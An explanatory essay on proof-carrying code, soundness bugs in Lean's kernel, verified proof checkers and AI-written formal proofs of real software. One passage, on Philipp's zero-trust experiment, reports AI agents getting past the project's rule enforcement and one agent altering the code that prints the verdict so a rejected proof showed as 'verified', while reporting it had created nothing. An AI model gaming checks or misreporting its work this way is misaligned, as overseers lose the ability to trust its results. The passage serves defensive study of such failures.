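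Java and Microsoft's .NET took up a simple form of the idea. Their programs include type declarations that the receiving computer checks. The textbook chapter *Proof-Carrying Code* places this approach at one end of a range, with foundational proofs at the other. But most of the software industry relies on digital signatures, which confirm who released a program and that nobody has changed it since, and on sandboxes, which limit what a program can do while running.

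Proof-carrying code probably failed to spread mainly because it took more work than the alternatives. A company can sign any existing program in moments, or put it in a sandbox without changing how its developers work. Proof-carrying code needs a new proof for every program, and in the 1990s producing one required a special compiler or an expert. Necula also pointed out that widespread use would require all receivers to adopt the same logic, including its rules for arithmetic. Few companies had a reason to do all this work when the alternatives were good enough.

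Chlipala's *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* (2026) describes gaps in both alternatives, signatures and sandboxes. A valid signature gives no protection if the author is malicious or makes a mistake, or if someone has compromised the author's systems. In one well-known case, a new maintainer took over a popular JavaScript package, event-stream, and added a hidden attack that worked only in particular circumstances involving bitcoin. A sandbox can stop a program from reaching forbidden files, but often only by halting it partway through a task. It cannot show that the program's results are correct, and it usually cannot stop the program from leaking secrets through its timing.

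Signatures are particularly weak when the author is an AI system, since the receiver may know which system wrote the code and still have no reason to trust it. AI systems such as Trivet are also making proofs much easier to produce. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The agents write invariants and other proof hints along with each program, and use the verifier's output to repair failed attempts. The receiver does not have to trust the AI system that wrote the proof. An AI system can also add run-time tests, like the one in line 3 of the packet filter, wherever they make the proof easier.

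### A prototype for AI-written code

*Vision Paper* (Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford, 2024) presents an early prototype called "proof-carrying code completions". The user describes a task and chooses safety properties from a list, so that people with no training in logic can use the tool. GPT-4 then writes the program in Dafny. The program can affect files only through a fixed set of operations, and it must be proved to meet each operation's conditions before using it. If verification fails, GPT-4 gets the error messages and tries again, up to five attempts in all.

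The researchers tested the prototype on one task, adding a filename to the folder path `/home/user/documents/`. Without the prototype, GPT-4 wrote Python code that would accept `../../etc/passwd` as the filename. Each `..` moves up one folder, so such a name can lead to files outside the intended folder. With the prototype, GPT-4's first attempt passed verification. The request used about 3,350 tokens (short pieces of text) and cost about 11 cents.

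This shows that the approach can work, but a single task can't establish a success rate. The researchers also wrote the conditions by hand. GPT-4's program required its caller to supply a safe filename instead of checking the filename itself. Dafny enforces this requirement on other Dafny code, but a program in another language could still pass in a dangerous name. The user must also trust Dafny's verifier, which searches for much of the proof itself and is far more complicated than Necula and Lee's five-page checker.

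If a program's stated assumptions contradict each other, anything can be proved from them, and the verifier will accept any code. The researchers tested for this by adding a false statement to the program, one of their precautions that applies to any such system. If the verifier had accepted the statement, the assumptions would have been inconsistent.

### Exchanging code without trust

Necula and Lee's *Safe, Untrusted Agents Using Proof-Carrying Code* (1998) proposed attaching proofs to programs that move between computers. Chlipala extends this to AI agents that improve themselves by copying code from one another. An agent could install a new software module almost at once, even one from a competitor, whereas people need years to learn a skill from someone else. Chlipala expects this to lead to a market in which agents try different ways of improving and sell their best results.

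A buyer in such a market could not analyse every module from scratch, but the seller knows why the module works and can supply a proof. The buyer then doesn't need to trust the seller. Chlipala describes three kinds of specification a proof might cover. *Functional correctness* specifies exactly what the module computes and usually takes the most work to prove. *Isolation* requires only that the module does not interfere with other parts of the system. *Side-channel security* rules out leaks through timing or other physical effects.

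The same arrangement could work within one company, with an AI system producing training and deployment code and the company receiving it. It is most convincing for ordinary software modules. Much of what an AI system can do comes from the numbers it learned in training, and a proof about the code that multiplies those numbers does not show how the model will behave.

### Who writes the policy

With proof-carrying code, the receiver chooses the policy, and that policy can be wrong even if every proof is valid. Necula and Lee's packet policy allowed an 8-byte read to start at any multiple of 8 below the packet's length. With a 65-byte packet, a filter could therefore start a read at offset 64 and get seven bytes from beyond the packet's end. This is harmless if the operating system leaves the space after each packet empty, but otherwise it could reveal other data.

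Necula and Lee also suggested that a producer could propose a new policy, which the receiver would accept after showing that it implies some basic notion of safety. If the producer is an AI system, the receiver would need to check that implication as strictly as it checks the code. Otherwise, the untrusted system could choose rules that its program already satisfies. Chlipala warns that a proof of the wrong property can be worse than no proof, because it gives people false confidence.

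## How far the proof checker can be trusted

A company that runs AI-written code because it comes with a proof depends on the program that checks the proof. In the logics that proof assistants use, every statement follows from a contradiction. If a soundness bug in the checker lets an author prove a contradiction, the author can prove that any unsafe program is safe.

### Two ways to build a kernel

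A proof assistant is a large program, and most of it helps users find proofs. Its developers keep that part out of the trusted base by sending every proof through the kernel. If a search procedure has a bug, or an AI system invents a step, the kernel should reject the resulting bad proof.

The British computer scientist Robin Milner devised one way to enforce this in the 1970s. His programming language, ML, supports *abstract types*, whose values only a fixed set of functions can create. In his design, "theorem" is an abstract type, and the functions that create theorems are the rules of logic. To prove that "*A* and *B*" implies "*B* and *A*", a program calls five of them:

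1. Assume "*A* and *B*".
2. Derive *B* from it.
3. Derive *A* from it.
4. Combine the two into "*B* and *A*".
5. Turn the assumption into a condition, which gives "if *A* and *B*, then *B* and *A*".

Each function checks its own step, so the system needs to keep only the final theorem, not a record of the steps. HOL4 and Isabelle use this design.

Lean and Rocq instead build a *proof object*, which records the whole proof. In these systems, a proof of "*A* and *B*" is a pair containing a proof of each, and a proof of "if *P*, then *Q*" is a function that turns any proof of *P* into a proof of *Q*. The proof object for the example above is therefore a function that swaps the two halves of a pair. The kernel checks it much as a compiler checks the types in an ordinary program. Users can save the proof object and recheck it with another kernel, possibly one written by different people in a different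 language.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

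Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traced the problem to a missing check. Lean users can define new types of data, and the kernel converts some complicated definitions into a simpler form before checking them. This conversion could drop part of a definition, so the kernel never checked that part. The contradiction relied on a definition that Lean's logic forbids. The normal user interface would have caught it, but a program can bypass the interface and send definitions straight to the kernel.

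nanoda did check that part of the definition. But Kumar's disproof passed a week-old version of nanoda that had an unrelated bug, a missing check somewhere else. In the place that Lean's kernel never inspected, the disproof used an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Bailey's project had already fixed this second bug a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report.

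Lean's developers had a fix for the bug ready within an hour of the report. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug could get past even comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs from untrusted authors. Comparator builds the proof in a sandbox and exports the proof object. Outside the sandbox, it then runs the kernel on the exported proof and checks that the theorem is the one the user asked for. This stops hostile code from tampering with the check, but it doesn't help if the kernel is wrong. Patrick Hulin had found another soundness bug with GPT-5.6 Sol a few days earlier. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that this one did not affect comparator, because it required hostile code to run in the same process as the kernel.

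Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel for bugs, and it found several more programming mistakes. nanoda caught all of them, and the developers have fixed them.

A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because Mario Carneiro had copied the design of the faulty part. Having several kernels therefore helps only to the extent that their developers make different mistakes. *Lean4Lean* describes how Carneiro wrote the kernel in Lean so that he could prove facts about it. De Moura expects that the proof, then unfinished, would have exposed the bug once it reached the faulty part.

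Nobody has shown that AI systems look for such bugs unprompted. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in slides by de Moura, warned that "reinforcement learning is just so good at finding these backdoors". But Joachim Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. Breitner works on Lean, so he would probably have heard of a clear case.

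### Are proof objects worth storing?

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, responded five days after Kumar published the disproof. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he argued that Milner's abstract type makes proof objects unnecessary. Proof objects also take up a lot of memory, and he compared storing them to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it doesn't work when the first one breaks down. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

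Paulson also objects to what Lean and Rocq build into their kernels. Lean's kernel has rules for complicated data types, Rocq's has rules for recursive functions, and both have led to soundness bugs. Developers of the HOL systems instead construct such types and functions outside the kernel, from a few basic axioms. This is tedious, but a mistake in the construction cannot produce a contradiction. For users who care most about soundness, Paulson recommends HOL4 or HOL Light, or best of all Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. He also acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs.

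De Moura's case for proof objects assumes an attacker who ignores the rules of the programming language and could write compiled proof files directly or alter the proof assistant's memory while it runs. The kernel should therefore run as a separate process and reject bad input on its own, which is easy to arrange if it receives a complete proof object. He also argues that the second kernel did make the attack harder, because the attacker needed different bugs in two programs and an out-of-date copy of one of them.

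The later bug hunt weakens Paulson's claim that independent checkers never help, since one of them, nanoda, caught every further mistake. It answers him only partly, though, because the AI search found those bugs before kernels disagreed in ordinary use. Paulson's point about kernel size is stronger, but it is separate from whether a system stores proof objects. Appel's foundational proof-carrying code stored complete proofs and still needed only a few axioms. Lean's developers are now simplifying their kernel too.

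For AI-written proofs, stored proof objects seem worth the memory, because the receiver can check them without running any of the author's code outside a sandbox. With Milner's design alone, the receiver has to run the author's proof program. If it runs in a sandbox, the receiver has to trust a theorem that exists only inside that sandbox.

### A kernel with a proof of its own

After the July bugs, Breitner wanted a checker whose approval could be trusted completely. He asked Claude to modify nanoda to justify each step of every proof in a simple form of set theory. After a few weeks, this version could handle a large part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but the extra work made it too slow for practical use. Breitner then turned to proving, just once, that a checker is correct for all proofs. The choice resembles the one between translation validation and a verified compiler.

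The result was con-leche, which Lean's developers included in an October 2026 release. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes it as the first kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

"Consistent" here means that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A model interprets each type as a set and each expression as a member of its type's set. In Lean, a statement is a type and its proofs are members of that type, so a statement with a proof corresponds to a set with at least one member. Lean's standard false statement corresponds to the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of that statement, the empty set would have a member, which is impossible.

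The theorem assumes that the set theory is consistent. Lean's logic needs somewhat more than ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) cites the known result that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if ZFC remains consistent after adding infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", a kind of extremely large infinite set. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes such translations between type theory and set theory as reassuring for mathematicians used to set theory. The assumption cannot be removed altogether, because Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

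The proof does not make con-leche slow. On Mathlib, it executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel, and it checks the whole library in about 100 seconds using eight threads.

But, like CompCert's proof, this one does not cover the machine code that an ordinary compiler produces. Lean's compiler could have a bug, or its *runtime*, the supporting code that manages memory and does arithmetic on very large numbers, could have one. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, then helped to prove that this version, con-ron, refines con-leche's checking algorithm.

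A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so if both checkers accept a proof, such a bug is unlikely to be the reason. Wheeler's double-compiling defence against hidden backdoors relies on similar reasoning. But the checkers share an algorithm and a consistency theorem, so a mistake in the statement of that theorem could affect both.

### An AI-written checker for AI-written proofs

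Claude wrote con-leche and also writes many of the proofs that con-leche checks. Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent, so Claude's intentions would matter only if that proof exploited a bug in the official kernel, or if the theorem did not mean what Lean's developers think it means.

The first danger is real, given the bugs of July 2026. But con-leche reduces what the official kernel has to be right about from every new proof that an AI system submits to one fixed proof. Experts can study that proof for as long as they like and recheck it with nanoda and other kernels. As with HOL4, rechecking it with con-leche itself would add little.

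Guarding against the second danger requires people to read the theorem and the definitions it uses. A second compiler or a third kernel cannot do this for them. The theorem also covers only what con-leche accepts, so it would not reveal a hidden rule for rejecting certain good proofs. Comparing con-leche's verdicts with those of other kernels could reveal such a rule, but only if someone happened to test a proof that triggered it.

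### Bugs around the kernel

A proof about a program can be valid even though the program fails when it runs. In spring 2026, a team of ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file of less than 1 gigabyte always gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how the blogger kirancodes had Claude attack lean-zip with fuzzing tools over a weekend. He first removed the theorems and documentation, because Claude might give up too easily if it knew the code was verified.

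In more than 105 million runs, Claude found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found a serious one in Lean's runtime. When a program requested an enormous block of memory, the calculated size could wrap round to a small number, and the program could then write past the end of the block it received. The bug affected every version of Lean up to then. Claude also found that lean-zip crashed on a small archive whose stated size was enormous and false. The agents had proved nothing about the part that reads archives. The bugs found in tests of CompCert were also outside the verified parts.

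A fault in the compiled code can also produce a false proof. Researchers at the security company Trail of Bits used GPT-5.6 to find a bug in the Lean function that extracts part of a text. Ilunga (2026) explains in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* that when the starting position is extremely large, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but its compiled version returned the whole text. The researchers used both results to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from this contradiction they "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

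The false proof used an optional feature that runs compiled code and adds its result as an axiom, so accepting the proof means trusting the compiler as well as the kernel. The kernel itself had not made a mistake. Lean's command for listing a theorem's axioms shows the added axiom, so a receiver can automatically reject such proofs by allowing only the standard axioms. The receiver then loses a fast way to do large calculations.

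### Four tests for an AI-written proof

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, which may be written to mislead the user or exploit bugs. In November 2026, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard described four tests for such proofs in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean*.

The first question is whether the Lean statement matches the intended theorem. In October, OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code did not state the main result, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

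Next, all the code must compile, which can be difficult for very large proofs. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also put the code in a sandbox before trying to compile it, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files.

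The remaining tests are whether the code proves the statement and whether several kernels accept the proof. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* also requires that the build include the file with the main theorem and that the proof use only the standard axioms. Otherwise an author could leave the crucial file out of the build or assume the difficult part as an axiom.

On 20 November, nine days after Buzzard's post, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he found with Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean. The table combines the results of the tests on this proof from the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

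| Test | Result for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Right statement | Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts had vetted it |
| Full compilation | All 175,187 modules compiled, and dozens of people obtained the same exported proof |
| Proves that statement from permitted axioms | Two independent tools matched the theorem to Mathlib's statement, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms |
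| Accepted by other kernels | The official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron and others accepted it |

The two communities certified the proof the day after its release. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) pointed out that nobody had yet understood it.

The exported proof was about 62 gigabytes, which supports Paulson's complaint about size. But because it was only data, people could check it without running any of the code that came with it. nanoda checked it in 28 minutes on 80 threads, and con-leche in just over three minutes on 64. At first, the versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not process the proof because they did not support one kind of definition it used.

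De Moura warns that the current method will not scale to the billion-line libraries that some Lean users now propose. His team is working on more compact formats and on ways to recheck only what has changed.

### Verified checkers for solvers

Many tools for verifying ordinary software do not use a kernel. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, translates a program and its specification into logical formulas and sends them to the SMT solver z3. As in Alive2, a solution to a formula would be a counterexample, so Verus accepts the program if z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every formula. An "unsatisfiable" result comes with nothing to inspect, whereas z3 can back up a "satisfiable" result with a solution that anyone can check. z3 has had dozens of soundness bugs.

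The remedy is to have the solver produce a certificate. Suppose it reports that no values of *x* and *y* satisfy all four of these conditions:

1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

The certificate has two steps. The first derives *x* from conditions 1 and 2, because if *x* were false, condition 1 would require *y*, which would make condition 2 fail. The second derives a contradiction from *x* and conditions 3 and 4, because condition 3 now requires *y*, which makes condition 4 fail. Each step lists the conditions it uses, so the checker doesn't have to search and can be a simple program.

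In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Tobias Philipp (2026) had AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, build verified checkers for such certificates. For nearly every type of certificate, the agents wrote two checkers. They first defined the rules in Isabelle, proved them sound and generated a slow reference checker from the definitions. Then they wrote a faster one in Rust and verified it with Verus. The agents produced about 45,000 lines of Isabelle and 87,000 lines of Rust for the three fast checkers. A person reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs.

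Philipp modified z3 to output certificates and ran Verus on 20 Rust packages, which produced 3,726 formulas. The checkers confirmed all of z3's answers in about the time Verus's own verification took. But the 20 packages were example programs and the checkers themselves, so we can't tell from this result how many answers the checkers could confirm for other code.

The agents also modified clingo, a solver that can search for attacks on a security protocol or for the cheapest set of defences. Two checkers accepted the proofs from 15,662 of 15,693 runs, and the other 31 runs produced no valid proof.

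Verifying the Rust checkers with Verus makes them depend on z3, the solver they are supposed to check. Philipp used the new checkers to confirm every answer z3 gave while they were being verified. This would be circular if there were no other checkers, but the Isabelle checkers depend on neither Verus nor z3.

Comparing tools with the verified checkers and other independent tests exposed soundness bugs in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. One of the solvers, Sundance, ignored commands that withdraw an assumption, so it could output a valid proof about a different problem. A checker must therefore read the original problem for itself, just as the receiver of proof-carrying code must regenerate the verification condition.

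Philipp then tested the whole system with deliberate faults. The verified checkers rejected all five false certificates, and another checker rejected all 39 faults in the translation from programs to formulas. But 14 of 17 attacks succeeded against the ordinary software that enforced the project's rules. For example, the software stopped agents from changing an approved specification in an editor, but not from the command line. It also accepted tests that tested nothing. An AI agent devised another attack but reported that it had created nothing. The attack changed the unproved code that prints the verdict, so that a checker printed "verified" for a proof it had rejected.

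After Philipp's fixes, the system stopped all of these attacks, but it might not stop new variants. The specifications also still allow some backdoors. They require only that the checkers be sound, so a checker that secretly copied its input elsewhere would meet them.

Because nearly all the agents used the same model, they may make the same mistakes. Checking the proofs with different kernels and solvers reduces this risk for the proofs, but not for the specifications or the reviews. Reviewers found flaws in one specification in four of six rounds, while the automatic validator reported complete success every time. Philipp suggests using a second family of models for one checker in each pair.

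## What AI systems have proved about real programs, and at what cost

A reliable proof checker lets a company accept proofs from an AI system it doesn't trust, but the AI system still has to find those proofs. Until recently, only experts could write proofs for sizable programs, and it took them years. The usual example is seL4, an operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines of C. Its proof took 20 person-years and is 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for each line of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

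### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the startup Theorem. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, none of which it had written.

Existing tests supplied the specifications. All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzzing tests on open-source software. To fuzz a library, developers write a short program, or entry point, that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library, for instance as a file to parse. The fuzzer then watches for crashes. Anthropic and Theorem automatically turned these test programs into formal statements of this kind:

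For every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved the absence of crashes for 239 entry points used in fuzz testing. The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never test them all.

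The proofs concern programs compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design, and rely on a formal model of the processor and of the Linux services the programs use. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of Rocq, with about 600,000 for a binary (a compiled program) of 18,000 instructions. That is roughly 33 lines of proof per instruction. By comparison, the largest of Necula and Lee's packet filters had 47 instructions and no loops.

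A proof attempt fails if the code is wrong, and the place where it gets stuck often points to the mistake. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One bug, in the XML-reading library libexpat, meant that certain inputs could make the program write past the end of a buffer.

The property Claude proved, that the code never crashes, is fairly weak. A decompression library that returned an empty file for every input would have this property. Like most automated tests, a no-crash proof misses the silent logic errors that Anthropic studied in December, unless they lead to a crash. In one case Claude went further and proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows RFC 1950, the published standard for that compression format. This was possible because the standard already defined correct behaviour in detail.

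Each proof also covers only the ways its test program uses the library. An application that calls the same functions in a different order could still crash.

### Why the proofs are about machine code

Anyone who relies on a proof about source code must also trust the compiler, unless someone has verified it. Anthropic and Theorem avoided this by proving facts about the compiled binary. If the compiler introduces a memory error, the proof fails.

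Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives further reasons for this choice. A processor's instructions are simpler to define than a full programming language, so people have less to check in a model of them. The same model works for programs in any language, including hand-optimised machine code. The proofs are longer, but this matters less when an AI system writes them and a program checks them.

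The disadvantage is that each proof applies to only one binary. Anthropic and Theorem combined their libraries with musl, a small version of the standard C library. They acknowledge that most people use these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with a larger version, glibc. For those people, the proofs are good evidence that the source code is sound, but they still have to trust the compiler and glibc.

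The security companies Zellic and V12 are trying to extend the method to x86. In October 2026, about six weeks after starting, they released a proof covering every run of a small x86 program that uses glibc. Before reaching its own first line, such a program typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as a RISC-V program with musl. The start-up code includes a routine that compares two pieces of text. The musl version has 14 instructions and 4 jumps, while the glibc version for the processor the companies chose has 316 instructions and 45 jumps.

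The theorem assumes that the program runs on that processor and that its requests to Linux for memory never fail. It also allows the program to crash during start-up, though it limits what the program may output before crashing. So far the model supports only single-threaded programs, which run one sequence of instructions at a time.

### Signal's messaging code

Google DeepMind took the same approach with Signal, an encrypted messaging app. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) presented AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that write proofs in Lean. The agents proved that Signal's core cryptographic protections hold down to the level of machine instructions. A proof that the code never crashes would be of little use here, because a program could send every message unencrypted without crashing.

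EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proof covers a small program that uses Signal's library to set up one-to-one sessions and exchange messages, but not the rest of the library. EconoTimes gives the proof's length as about 6.5 million lines of Lean, whereas the summary of DeepMind's announcement mentions more than three million.

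*AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that the work took four weeks, and that DeepMind says such tasks used to take teams of experts years. Experts decided what to prove, the agents wrote the proofs, and people had to review only about 1% of the codebase. If the codebase includes the proofs, that 1% is still tens of thousands of lines. As with con-leche, people have to read the definitions and theorems, here to judge whether they express what "secure" should mean.

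DeepMind also tested the system by putting two already fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This is a useful test of a specification, because faulty code would also satisfy one that is too weak. But two bugs test only the parts of the specification that they violate.

### Agents working alone

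Experts planned both of these projects. Other researchers have measured what agents can prove with less help.

In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) had an agent write a program that imitates a simple RISC-V processor with 47 instructions. After they supplied the requirements, nobody intervened. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, wrote the main part of the program in Rocq, stated the theorems and proved them. A tool then translated this part into C++.

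One of the 47 instructions jumps to an address that the program has calculated. The agent proved four facts about it:

- The new address is the value in a given register plus a fixed offset, with the last bit set to 0.
- The last bit of the new address is always 0.
- A second register receives the address of the instruction after the jump, so that the program can return there later.
- All other registers and the memory stay the same.

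Without the last theorem, a version that made the right jump but damaged an unrelated register would pass.

The agent finished within 30 minutes. It wrote 1,859 lines of Rocq, which became 2,848 lines of C++. The program passed all 265 tests and didn't crash or hang on 98.2 million fuzzing inputs. When the researchers tried Dafny instead of Rocq, the agent didn't complete the verification in the same time. They think this is because Rocq shows exactly what remains to be proved after a failed attempt, while Dafny's solver often runs out of time. But one run with each tool is weak evidence for a general difference.

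The proofs show that the program satisfies theorems the agent chose itself. If the agent misread the requirements, the same mistake could appear in both the program and the theorems. A language model also wrote the 265 tests, so they might not reveal the mistake. The C++ translation tool and the input and output code have not been proved correct.

A second experiment used much harder proofs. *Separation logic* is a way of reasoning about programs that change memory. The statement

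*x* ↦ 3 ∗ *y* ↦ 5

means that memory cell *x* holds 3 and a different cell *y* holds 5. The symbol ∗ requires the two parts of memory not to overlap. Suppose a piece of code takes any state satisfying *P* to a state satisfying *Q*. Then it also takes any state satisfying *P* ∗ *R* to one satisfying *Q* ∗ *R*, because it never touches the memory that *R* describes. A proof about one piece of code can therefore ignore everything that the code doesn't use. This is particularly helpful when several threads run at once, since each can be treated separately as long as it stays within its own memory. For shared data, a thread may have to take a lock first, and it then owns that data until it releases the lock.

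Iris is a large Rocq library for this kind of reasoning, and proving a single lemma can take an expert days. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, gave its lemmas one at a time to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.7. Their system, Aria, allows the agent up to thirty attempts, checks each one with Rocq's kernel, and returns the error and the unproved goals. Aria also blocks both new axioms and placeholders that skip part of a proof, and checks that the agent hasn't altered or deleted the lemma.

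Claude proved every lemma: 4,257 in the core of Iris, 217 about Rust's standard libraries, 318 about regular languages (simple patterns in text), and 72 that nobody had yet carried over to the Lean version of Iris. Earlier AI systems had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in their own tests, and about one in eight of the regular-language theorems. Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction* that language models suit this task because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model must try again.

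But Claude had important advantages. Experts had already stated the lemmas correctly and arranged them so that each could build on earlier ones. The original Iris proofs are also public, so the model may have seen many of them in training. The Lean lemmas are a better test in this respect, although they too have Rocq originals.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that removes most of these advantages. It consists of 43 projects adapted from existing software, including data structures, blockchain protocols and distributed systems, with 743 functions and 2,705 specifications in total. For each project, the researchers provide the specifications and the type of every function. The agent must write the functions and prove in Lean that they meet all the specifications. In a small banking example, one specification requires a newly created account to have a balance of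 0.

The researchers tested four configurations of leading models. The best completed 27 of the 43 projects (63%), but none completed any of the 10 hardest, even when the researchers supplied working code and asked only for the proofs. Many of the remaining specifications describe how several parts of a project must fit together. Agents tended to try to prove each specification separately instead of building a set of shared lemmas, as experts had already done for Iris. Agents could sometimes make a proof easier by writing simpler code, but in harder projects, rewriting one function often broke proofs elsewhere.

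Some of the benchmark's specifications and sample programs were wrong, even after human review. The researchers therefore let agents submit a proof that no program could meet a specification, or that a sample program violated one. These proofs exposed several errors while the researchers were preparing the benchmark.

### From finding proofs to choosing what to prove

For sequential code with a clear specification, writing the proof is probably no longer the main obstacle. The strongest evidence is that Claude proved properties of many existing libraries that weren't designed with proofs in mind. Vero shows that agents can still fail on larger projects when nobody plans the proof for them, but people can supply a plan with far less effort than a full proof, as Breitner did when supervising Claude on con-leche.

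Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that the difficult part is now choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. In one case they discuss, Boris Cherny, who leads work on Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write a Lean model of the company's toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts produced 16 proposed bug fixes, some for bugs that depended on the timing of concurrent operations. Tolmach and Klaus regard this as an excellent way to find bugs, but it didn't show that the toolkit was correct, because the proofs were about Claude's model and the real code could behave differently. Proofs about machine code don't have this problem, although they still depend on a model of the processor and on the specification.

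In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technology but complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things. A library proved never to crash and one proved to follow a published standard could both be called formally verified, yet the first might return a wrong answer every time.

### Concurrent code

Concurrent programs are harder to verify because their threads can interleave in many ways. Two threads of ten steps each can run in 184,756 orders. A fault may appear in just one of them, so tests can easily miss it.

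The best evidence that AI systems can help with such code comes from xv6, a small operating system that MIT uses for teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to verify the xv6 kernel on a model of a RISC-V computer with eight processor cores. The model allows interrupts at any moment, a disk that writes to memory while programs run, and power failures. They built their method on Iris, which let them reason about one function or one core at a time.

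The main theorem describes what a user can see. For example, if the user types `echo hello world`, the only permitted output is `hello world` or one of a short list of error messages. This is demanding because a mistake in scheduling, memory management or the file system could produce other output. The theorem covers the exact bytes of the compiled kernel and the initial disk, so the compiler does not have to be trusted.

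The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official RISC-V model, which belongs to the trusted base. It took 102 days, including the time to develop the method. If both researchers worked on it full-time, that is a little over half a person-year, compared with 20 person-years for seL4, which is only slightly larger. The comparison is rough because the theorems are different, but it suggests that this work took far less effort.

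| Project | Size of the code | Lines of proof | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | 23 per line |
| Open-source libraries (typical binary) | 18,000 instructions | 600,000 | 33 per instruction |
| xv6 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly, or 8,725 instructions | 1.6 million | 240 per line, or 183 per instruction |
| RISC-V interpreter | 2,848 lines of C++ | 1,859, including the program in Rocq | 0.7 per line |

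The ratio of proof length to code length used to be a fair guide to human effort, but it no longer is. The xv6 proof has about ten times as many lines per line of code as seL4's but took much less labour. Long proofs still use computing time and storage, which has made the largest Lean proofs difficult to check.

Claude verified xv6 with help from Kaashoek and Zeldovich, whose prompts contained about three times as much text as their paper. They designed the overall plan and many of the intermediate specifications. Vero's agents had trouble with this kind of planning.

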